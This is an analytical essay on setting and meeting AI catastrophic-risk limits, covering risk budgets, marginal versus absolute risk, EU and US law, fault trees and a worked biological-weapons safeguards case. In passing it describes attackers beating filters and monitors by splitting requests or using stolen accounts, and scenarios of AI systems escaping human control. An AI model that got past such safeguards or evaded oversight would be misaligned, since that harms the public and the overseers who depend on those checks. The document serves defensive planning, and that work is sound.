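A required argument also depends heavily on who judges it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that a policy built on flexibility and strong arguments depends on trust in the company, since the company can rewrite the policy at any time. Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, however, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

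Outside review can narrow this gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data, so lack of access alone does not explain its doubt.

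Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. An auditor who tested only the current models could not have confirmed or refuted the determination.

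A developer could make this form easier to test by first publishing the findings that would defeat each claim, and only then writing the argument. For instance, it might state that its claim about jailbreaks fails if any outside team extracts a complete attack plan in under 100 hours. This would bring back some of the rigidity that Anthropic wanted to avoid, but the developer could openly change the test when a better one appeared.

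### Choosing how much risk to allow

Risk tolerance is partly a value judgement, so no experiment can settle it. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways other industries set it. Regulators look at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, copy another industry's limits, or weigh costs against benefits.

Most of the regulators reviewed appear to have copied existing limits, which may explain why many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. A 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people would be acceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, but a hundred times too high under Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations. An AI developer that copied an existing limit could therefore choose one that suited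 it.

Few regulators have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The maritime industry came close by calculating how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks and applying that ratio to shipping. It measured benefits by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect the value of, say, a fundamental scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues still think a cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

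Many industries use two risk limits to handle the cost of safety measures. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Unlike a single limit, this principle gives a company a reason to keep reducing risk once it is under the upper limit, though critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

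Once a company or regulator has set a risk limit, it can use the limit directly or indirectly. To use it directly, the company estimates the risk before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. If the estimate is above the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. To use it indirectly, the company works out beforehand which capabilities would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it down. Those capabilities become the triggers for the safeguards, and later decisions depend on tests of what the model can do.

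In the cyberattack example, suppose that 20 groups would try each year. To keep the total added risk no higher than 1 in 10,000, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million. A model that raised it by more would need safeguards. Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for basing such triggers only on whether a capability could cause great harm, and not on how likely that harm is. This can make a trigger too strict if, for example, few attackers could get access to the model.

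They recommend that companies define risk limits now, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Until risk estimates improve, a limit should inform a decision without determining it. A company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to block a release.

This recommendation assumes that developers can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty than they can measure risks. Anthropic's later experience with ambiguous biology tests weakens that assumption, though it doesn't show that risk estimates are any better. Most AI risks have few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

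A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate between assessors. For instance, one could judge how much a model helps attackers plan a biological weapon, and another how much it helps them release it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to adjust their estimate to reach a desired total. But someone must still combine the estimates, and could choose a method that gives a lower total.

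The argument for setting limits anyway is that developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model. If a company sets a limit before it has a finished product to sell, that choice becomes visible, and it is harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

### From an industry limit to a limit per developer

A regulator that cares about total risk would set a limit for the whole industry, but each developer needs a limit that it can meet by itself. Write $L$ for the industry's yearly limit, $N$ for the number of developers and $p$ for each one's share. If the developers' risks are equal and independent, then

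$$1 - (1 - p)^N = L$$

and for small risks $p$ is roughly $L/N$. An industry limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, divided among ten developers, gives each a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer that keeps four equally risky models in use throughout the year could then allow each about 1 in 40,000. If it added four more without withdrawing any, the limit for each would fall to 1 in 80,000.

The developer's limit therefore has to cover all its models together, including old ones. A developer can withdraw a model from its own products, but it can't recall a stolen copy or one whose weights it has published. Such copies would use up part of the limit for later years.

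New entrants cause a similar problem. If five more developers joined and each used the same limit of 1 in 10,000, the industry's total risk would rise to about 1 in 670, 50% more than the regulator allowed, even though every developer complied. The regulator could recalculate the shares each year or keep part of the allowed total in reserve. It could also give larger shares to developers with more capable models, but this would let the most dangerous projects take the most risk.

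Dividing a limit by type of accident works in much the same way. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the sum of the old ones. Koessler and colleagues use this case to show that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. A developer that applied the full limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to power grids, hospitals and water systems could create three times its share of the risk.

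The assumption of independence matters less for small risks, but it can still mislead. If the same attack would work with any of several models, adding up the developers' risks overstates the total, which errs on the side of caution. If attackers use one model to find a weakness and another to write the code, each developer might judge its own contribution harmless, and the sum would be too low. A regulator would need an industry-wide estimate to notice this underestimate.

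### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to marginal risk or to absolute risk, the total that remains. The strongest argument for an absolute limit is that the total risk is what matters to people who might die in an attack, whichever company contributed to it. An absolute limit also doesn't loosen when the world becomes more dangerous.

The strongest argument for a marginal limit is that no developer controls the total risk. If other companies' models already push the risk above an absolute limit, a careful developer would fail to meet that limit however safe its own model was. Anthropic cites a related problem to explain why it no longer promises to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other companies do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development,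 and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic presented this as a possibility to prepare for and acknowledged that it had not yet happened.

Koessler and colleagues favour marginal limits for risks that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. For a risk that AI creates, such as systems escaping human control, the baseline without AI is zero. They add that a marginal limit should use absolute units, such as extra deaths, because a 5 percent increase in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent increase in shark attack deaths.

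But many small permitted increments can add up to a large risk. Suppose each new model permanently adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, and each developer compares its model with the world just before release. Every model is within the limit, but after a hundred releases the yearly probability has risen by about 1 percentage point, ten times the industry limit in the earlier example.

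Substitution makes the problem worse. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, which together create a 1 percent yearly risk because attackers can use any one of them. Removing a single model would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero. If each model were instead compared with a world without any of the ten, each would add the full 1 percent, and all ten would fail. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do the same.

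A fixed baseline, such as the AI models of 2023, prevents the comparison point from rising with every release. It doesn't cap the total risk, since each new developer could still use up a full allowance. Capping the total requires an absolute limit for the industry, with each developer's share derived from it. A regulator could set the industry limit and every developer's share, but a single company can set only its own share.

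Anthropic's policy is meant to limit the use of marginal arguments through disclosure and internal approval. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

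The policy doesn't set an absolute level above which Anthropic would always stop, but it does limit when the company can use competition as a reason to continue. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic itself judges that it no longer has a significant lead.

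### What the law requires

The law currently sets some parts of a criterion and leaves the rest to developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under Commitment 4 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories set their own acceptance criteria in advance and justify them.

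For major risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, signatories must base their risk tiers on model capabilities, and may also use estimates of risk. When they apply the tiers, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and judge the overall systemic risk as well as each individual risk. They may go ahead with development or release only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again.

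This resembles the indirect use of a risk limit, except that a provider doesn't have to publish or even choose a numerical probability. Two providers could define different tiers for the same threat and both follow the Code, provided each could justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. Requiring providers to choose their tiers in advance makes it harder for them to lower the standard for a particular model, but it doesn't ensure that the standard was high enough.

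California's Senate Bill 53 is more specific about severity, and the example criterion borrowed its figures for harm. The bill covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to that much harm in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

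The definition also provides a partial comparison point by excluding risks from information publicly available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models. But the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material" and no period over which to measure that probability.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's definition. A developer can therefore use the same severity threshold in both states, but still has to decide at what probability of such an incident it would hold back a model.

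## Working backwards from the target to the measures

A developer can know exactly how much risk it may add and still not know how good its filters have to be, or whether better filters matter more than better security. To find out, it can start from the limit in its criterion and work backwards:

1. Fix the target, including the harm, the probability and the time period.
2. Draw the causal pathways, the chains of events that could lead to the harm.
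3. Find the points where a safeguard could break each pathway.
4. Divide the allowed risk among the pathways.
5. Work out how well the safeguards on each pathway must perform.
6. Choose measures that perform that well.
7. Run the plan forwards from today and look for gaps.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI developers in effect chose their safeguards first and then tolerated whatever risk was left, rather than working backwards from a risk target, and that they usually did so in a way outsiders couldn't make out.

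### Earlier methods of planning backwards

Planners in other fields have worked backwards for decades. John Robinson introduced "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited Amory Lovins with a similar approach to energy policy in the 1970s. Unlike forecasters, who ask what is likely to happen, backcasters choose a future they want and work back from it. Paehlke, quoted on the website Process Arts, defines the aim as finding out whether that future is physically feasible and which policies it would require. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson proposed the method for studying changes over 20 to 100 years. Governments use it too. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet presents it in guidance for policymakers as a workshop for finding what helps and what blocks a desired future.

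Elmore (1979), in *Backward mapping*, applied similar reasoning to public programmes. Elmore started with the behaviour that a law should change, and asked what the people closest to it could do and what they would need from those above them. Policymakers usually work in the other direction, from the aim of the law down through the agencies that carry it out. An AI developer could start with the employee who reviews suspicious accounts at night. If the target requires that employee to close a dangerous account within an hour, the board has to give them the authority to do it without waking a manager.

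Emergency planners turn a scenario into a measurable target. The *National Risk and Capability Assessment* explains how FEMA, the American emergency management agency, has communities ask which threats could affect them, what impacts those threats would have, and what capabilities they should therefore have. Suppose a town plans for an earthquake that leaves 5,000 people homeless. Its target might be to shelter all 5,000 within 24 hours. The town then compares this target with what it can do now. If it has beds for only 3,000, it has to close a gap of 2,000, perhaps with more equipment or better training. The third edition of FEMA's guide introduced standard wording for impacts and targets, which the agency expected to produce more specific, quantitative information (FEMA, 2020).

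This method assumes the earthquake happens and evaluates how well the town would respond. A developer that wants to prevent an attack also has to consider how likely the attack is and how much each safeguard would reduce that likelihood.

### Drawing the pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each pathway in terms of a hazard, an event and a consequence. If criminals attacked a power grid, the hazard might be a model that can find flaws in the grid's control software. The event would be the shutdown of the grid, and the consequence would be deaths in hospitals and unheated homes.

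These three parts are too coarse for choosing safeguards, so the developer has to fill in the steps between them. Campos and colleagues recommend two kinds of diagram from the nuclear and aviation industries. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial failure and works forwards through what could happen next.

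A fault tree for the blackout would branch into at least two routes, because the criminals could use the developer's product or a stolen copy of the model. Each route has several steps. On the product route, the group has to get past the safeguards, find a usable flaw with the model's help, break into the grid without being caught, and cause a blackout that operators can't quickly reverse. If the steps are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability of the whole route is

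$$P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots P(s_n \mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1})$$

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. A group that has beaten good safeguards is probably more skilled than average, so it may also be more likely to avoid the grid's defenders. When the probabilities are small, the developer can approximate the total by adding the probabilities of the separate routes.

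A safeguard can block a route by stopping any one step the attackers need, but this leaves the other routes open. For example, filters on the product don't stop someone who has stolen a copy of the model. If grid operators could restore power within an hour, they would limit the damage from both routes, and from attackers who use no AI. The developer doesn't run the grid, but before releasing its model, it could use the model to find flaws in the control software and report them to the operators.

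### Dividing the allowed risk

Campos and colleagues compare a developer's risk tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other threats. They suggest that experts guide the division, considering the benefits of each capability and the developer's priorities. A company has some freedom to allocate the most risk to its most profitable product, but it can't increase the total.

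The developer can divide one threat's share further among the routes to it. Suppose it allows an expected 0.002 severe attacks on infrastructure a year, or one every 500 years on average. (The numbers are invented, and this limit is looser than the one in the earlier criterion.) It might allocate 0.001 to misuse of its products and 0.0006 to stolen copies of the model, and keep 0.0004 in reserve for routes it hasn't thought of. Misuse gets the largest share because a smaller one would require stricter filters, which would also block engineers who use the model to defend the grid.

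If the developer later finds that its security is better than it needed to be, it can move part of the allowance for stolen copies to its products. But it needs good evidence for both figures, because it can't recall a stolen copy.

### How well the safeguards must work

Continuing the example, suppose that criminals would make 50 attempts a year to use the product in a severe attack. If the product had no safeguards, 20 percent of these attempts would go undetected by police and the grid's defenders, and 1 percent of the undetected attempts would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks each year would be

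$$50 \times 0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.1$$

or one every ten years. The target for this route is 0.001, a hundred times lower, so the safeguards may let through only 1 percent of attempts. This assumes that an attacker who can't get the model's help gives up or fails.

The developer might use two layers of safeguards, a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns across a user's whole history. If each lets through 10 percent of attempts and they work independently, together they let through 1 percent, which is just enough to meet the target.

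The filter and the monitor may not work independently. Attackers who beat the filter by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions may also be good at hiding the pattern from the monitor. If the monitor lets through half of the attempts that beat the filter, 5 percent of all attempts get past both. The expected number of attacks is 0.005 a year, five times the target, even though the monitor might still stop 90 percent of attempts in a separate test. To find out whether the layers are good enough together, the developer has to test the monitor on attempts that have already beaten the filter.

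The developer also has to define an attempt carefully. If an attacker can try ten times, and each try has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the attacker has nearly a 10 percent chance of getting through at least once, almost ten times what the target allows. Measuring the share of blocked requests can therefore make the safeguards look much better than they are, unless the developer also closes attackers' accounts and prevents them from opening new ones.

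If the layers still let through 5 percent, better detection by police and grid operators could meet the target by reducing the undetected share from 20 to 4 percent. The developer would then be relying on people it doesn't control, and would need evidence that they could sustain that performance.

### Pairing capabilities with controls

The developer can't do this calculation only once, because a more capable model would help more attackers succeed. Campos and colleagues deal with this by translating a risk tolerance into pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a Key Risk Indicator, a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. The other is for a Key Control Indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer must meet the matching control threshold.

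Write $k$ for the level of the risk indicator, $c$ for the strength of control, $R(k,c)$ for the yearly risk that the model of the pathways gives, and $T$ for the risk tolerance. The required control is

$$c^*(k) = \min\{c : R(k,c) \le T\}$$

In words, this is the weakest control that keeps the modelled risk at or below the tolerance. Any two of the three quantities (the risk indicator, the control and the tolerance) determine the third. In the invented example, the risk indicator could be an estimate of how often undetected attempts would succeed with the model's help:

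| Success rate of undetected attempts | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Largest share of attempts the safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.05% |

If the developer uses these rows as its thresholds, it needs to account for models that fall between them. A model with a success rate of 4 percent has crossed the 1 percent threshold but not the 5 percent one. With safeguards that let through 1 percent of attempts, it would create four times the allowed risk. The developer could avoid this by requiring the next row's safeguards before a model exceeds the current row's success rate.

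Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a pair. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1 percent. The difficult part is showing that this score and security level correspond to that risk.

One proposal is to ask a panel of experts, over several rounds, which tasks a model would have to complete to help attackers significantly. For example, the experts might identify the tasks that would raise a crime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Performance on those tasks could then serve as the risk indicator. A high score would indicate that the model could give real attackers that much help, but only as reliably as the experts had judged the tasks.

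Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for risk indicators outside the model, such as better software for running models as agents or criminals making more use of AI. In the invented example, if the number of attempts doubled from 50 to 100, the allowed share would halve, even if the model stayed the same.

Control indicators depend on the type of safeguard. For security, a developer might use RAND's levels if it has no finer measure. For safeguards on a product, it could use the results of jailbreak tests or the number of jailbroken conversations it detects each month. A low monthly number could mean either that few attackers get through or that the developer misses most of those who do.

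### When no control is good enough

A sufficiently capable model may need stronger safeguards than any available. In that case, Campos and colleagues require the developer to stop development until it has controls that meet the threshold. Anthropic commits to delay in narrower circumstances, which depend on how close its competitors are.

This could happen often, because developers have few ways to limit the most serious risks. Campos and colleagues expect the controls to be mostly fixed in practice, so developers will have to limit the model's capabilities instead. If the best safeguards in the example let through 0.5 percent of attempts, the developer could release a model that gave undetected attackers a 2 percent chance of success, but not a 5 percent chance. It might train the model on less material about attacking industrial systems, or offer its full abilities only to customers it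 had checked.

For the most capable models, the necessary controls may not exist. Campos and colleagues argue that once a model is clearly able to cause serious harm, capability tests can no longer show that it is safe. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't cause such harm, for example from methods that reliably detect deception. As of early 2025, they knew of no process that could give strong guarantees of this for large language models. A developer that followed their rule would have to stop at that level of capability and do research until such a process existed.

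Raising the risk tolerance would be easier. A developer may have good reasons to do so, such as new evidence about a model's benefits, but raising it only because the safeguards fell short would defeat the purpose of setting it first. A safer option is to divide the allowed risk differently among the routes to harm, provided another route has some to spare.

Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, so that developers don't reach this point with a finished model. Developers can set the tolerance, draw the pathways and define the thresholds without the model. They can also predict which thresholds it will cross by using scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance. If a company needs 18 months to strengthen its security and expects to cross the matching threshold in 12, it has to speed up the security work or delay training. It still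 has to measure what the model can do during training, because the prediction could be wrong.

### Choosing measures without a target

Before developers had quantitative targets, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias and discrimination.

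Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70 to 91 percent of the experts agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. For risk assessments before release, 70 to 86 percent agreed, and for outside audits before release, 62 to 87 percent did. At least 91 percent of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

These figures show how many experts expected a measure to help, but not by how much. Suppose all the experts agree that one measure would reduce a risk by 10 percent, while half think another would reduce it by 99 percent and the rest think it would do nothing. The first measure would rank higher, even though it could never meet a target of a 99 percent reduction.

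The survey also asked experts which combinations of measures they preferred, but without a target, nobody could say whether a combination was enough. Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well, and competent regulators would oversee them. Those assumptions leave out the hardest part for a developer, which is deciding whether its own filter is good enough.

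Once planners know what the measures have to achieve, they can still use a survey like this to find options and to notice measures that don't fit neatly into a pathway. Incident reporting wouldn't block any attempt in the invented example, but it could show that criminals were making 500 attempts a year rather than 50. One measure in the survey was a limit on intolerable risk set by a third party. A company that crossed the limit would have to halt development or deployment. Between 51 and 78 percent of the experts agreed that this would be effective.

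### Running the plan forwards

A plan that works on paper may still depend on people acting against their own interests. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) suggests checking for this by writing down a plausible scenario in which a policy makes the world better, and repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone involved is doing what best serves their interests.

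The group found a gap in its own plans this way. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman coder, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. The group revised the scenario to include an earlier crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its current priorities accordingly.

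A scenario can also show that a policy addresses the wrong part of a problem. In *AI 2027*, an American company uses an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system is aligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and perhaps lose control of the system, or stop and lose its lead. AI Futures Project argues that a law making developers liable for harm would do little to resolve this dilemma, though it might have prevented some risky releases earlier. The group accepts that liability could matter more if the main threat were misuse, because there would still be someone to enforce the law.

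Applying this approach to the invented cyberattack plan brings up possible events that the arithmetic leaves out. Criminals who found a way past both safeguards would have a reason to sell it, which could increase the number of attempts from 50 to 500. Security engineers would complain if the filter kept blocking their work, and the sales team would want to loosen it. Grid operators might spend less on their own defences if they believed the developer had solved the problem. A planner can write these events into the story and add a response to each, such as a team that fixes new jailbreaks within a day.

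Critics can object that people and governments don't reliably follow their interests. One reader of the AI Futures post argued that a leader's ego or whims can matter more than a country's incentives. The post allows for mistakes and coordination failures, but calls for the scenario to explain why an actor would pass up an opportunity.

Succeeding in one plausible scenario is a minimum standard. AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a building firm must submit with a bid. The client can use the blueprint to reject unrealistic plans, but submitting one doesn't guarantee the firm the contract. Detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. A story with ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance of following from the last has about an 11 percent chance of happening as written.

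Planners need to test a plan against several different futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), describes five, built by combining six major uncertainties about AI. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. A developer could check whether its safeguards would still meet the target if rivals published equally capable models, or if AI agents carried out most attempts to cause harm without human help.

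### Where the method goes wrong

A missing pathway makes all the other calculations too optimistic. Campos and colleagues give the example of AI models that can read very long documents. Developers had worried that a model would use knowledge from its training to help someone make a biological weapon. A model that can read long documents could also use knowledge that the user gives it. A company that had removed dangerous material from the training data would have dealt with only the first route.

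To find such pathways, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without keeping to a list of known risks. They also want outside testers to take part and developers to promise not to suppress the findings. Even so, nobody can show that the list of pathways is complete. The reserve of 0.0004 in the example would cover a small oversight, but a missed pathway that led to 0.01 attacks a year would add 25 times that amount.

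Safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Suppose attackers use a stolen employee account to bypass both the filter and the monitor in 2 percent of attempts. Even if the two layers fail independently in all other attempts, about 3 percent of attempts now get through, three times the allowed share. A third layer that stopped 90 percent of the remaining attempts would hardly help if the stolen account bypassed it too, because the total could never fall below 2 percent. The developer would do better to protect employee accounts, or to run one layer on a system that those accounts can't reach.

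Some shared failures are harder to see on a diagram. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures interact in complex, tightly connected systems and cause a catastrophe, even though each part seems to work as intended. A chain of separate steps describes such accidents poorly. For these risks, Chin suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding ways the interactions between parts of a system could become unsafe. Chin classifies weapons misuse as a mainly linear risk, so a chain of steps suits it better.

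Another mistake is to treat a necessary measure as a sufficient one. In the example, the developer can't meet its target without the filter, since the monitor alone would let through at least 10 percent of attempts. But the filter alone also lets through 10 percent, which is ten times the limit. Working backwards encourages this mistake because it tends to produce lists of necessary measures, and a developer that has installed everything on its list may believe it has finished. It still has to recalculate the total risk from the measured performance of all the safeguards and check that the result is within the limit.

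The calculation can look more exact than it is. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to amounts of risk is still difficult with current methods. In the invented example, suppose the number of attempts, the undetected share and the success rate could each be three times too high or too low, with 90 percent confidence. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the expected number of attacks with the planned safeguards is, with the same confidence, between 0.00015 and 0.0067 a year. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the target of 0.001, the developer would need safeguards that let through about 0.15 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent.

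Comparisons between safeguards are often more reliable than estimates of the total risk, because some of the uncertain numbers cancel out. A monitor that lets through half of the attempts that get past the filter leaves five times as much risk as one that lets through a tenth, whether criminals make 5 attempts a year or 500.

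## A worked case on biological and chemical weapons

For biological weapons, researchers have begun to measure some of the numbers a developer needs to work out which safeguards would meet a criterion. Anthropic has separate criteria for attackers who use a model to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and for those who use it to develop a new kind.

### Two criteria for two groups of attackers

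The known-weapons criterion applies once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The novel-weapons criterion applies once a model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The team's weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

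| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Individuals and fairly small teams | Any threat actor, including well-resourced teams |
| Required argument | The product or stolen weights won't make them significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | The same, for harm on the scale of COVID-19 |
| Likely safeguards on the product | Restrictions on the model, or quick detection of misuse, that attackers can't reliably and sustainably get around | The same, but strong enough that even well-resourced attackers probably can't jailbreak the model reliably |
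| Likely security | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates | Roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels |

The stronger attacker makes every part of the developer's task harder. If someone sold a working jailbreak for $100,000, few individuals could afford it, but a team with millions of dollars could. Trained scientists also need fewer answers and are better at noticing when the model is wrong, so a filter that lets through an occasional answer might stop a novice but not them. Their questions may look like ordinary research, so stricter filters would also block more honest scientists. The team can also hire hackers to steal the model's weights.

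The weapon's potential damage matters too. Suppose a novel weapon would kill 10 million people where a known one would kill 10,000, but attackers attempt it only one-fortieth as often. Expected deaths from the two would be equal only if an attempt with the novel weapon were 25 times less likely to succeed.

Anthropic's own plans are less demanding than this table. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, including filters, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security controls, and it expects to keep meeting the criterion. For novel weapons, it doesn't say that it expects to meet the criterion, but it promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

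### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

Anthropic doesn't define "significantly more likely". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use a number instead. The paper's hypothetical developer sets a limit on the expected harm its model adds each year, and argues that its safeguards keep the harm below that limit.

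The attackers in this example are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and it updates the model and its filters every 24 hours to block new ones.

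These safeguards reduce risk by costing attackers time, so that more of them give up before they succeed. The developer estimates the effect in four steps:

1. Estimate the existing risk. Experts judge how many people would attempt an attack each year, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed without the model, and how much damage a success would do.
2. Estimate the risk from an unprotected model. Capability tests help experts judge how much a version that answers every request would improve attackers' chances.
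3. Measure the time that safeguards cost. A paid red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes.
4. Calculate the risk again with the added time, and subtract the existing risk.

Write $a$ for the number of attempts a year, $D$ for the expected damage from a successful one, and $f(t)$ for the distribution of the time attackers spend. The added harm, or uplift, is

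$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{safe}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right]f(t)\,dt$$

where $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$ without the model, and $p_{\text{safe}}(t)$ is the chance with the protected model. (The paper's printed formula for existing risk has the unprotected model's success curve in place of $p_{\text{none}}$, apparently by mistake.) The developer gets $p_{\text{safe}}$ by delaying the unprotected model's curve, $p_{\text{open}}$:

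$$p_{\text{safe}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{open}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, $Q$ is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time spent getting around the safeguards, which varies between attackers. If an attacker would need 30 days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, and spends another 40 days on jailbreaks, they reach the same chance after 70 days.

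The developer tells red team members when it would have banned their accounts and adds a time penalty, because actual bans would keep interrupting the test. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

Experts have to supply most of the other inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two attempts a year, that a successful one would kill 10,000 people on average, and that safeguards double the time an attacker needs at every stage:

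| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.065% | 0.66% | 0.16% |

Someone who persists for 12 months with the protected model gets as far as they would have in six months with the unprotected one, so their chance of success is 1 percent rather than 3 percent. Without the model, attackers would kill an expected 13 people a year. The unprotected model would raise this to 132, and the protected one to 32. The protected model therefore adds 19 expected deaths a year.

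### The inputs that matter most

The number of deaths the model adds is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If there were 20 attempts a year instead of two, the protected model would add 190 deaths rather than 19. With two attempts and a complete failure of the safeguards, it would add 119. In this example, a tenfold error in the number of attempts changes the result more than the difference between working safeguards and none.

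Experts may find these inputs the hardest to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine experts estimated how AI would change the risk of one type of cyberattack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about other inputs. For biological weapons, experts have few past attacks to learn from. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, such attacks are rare partly because people with a motive seldom have the necessary expertise and resources.

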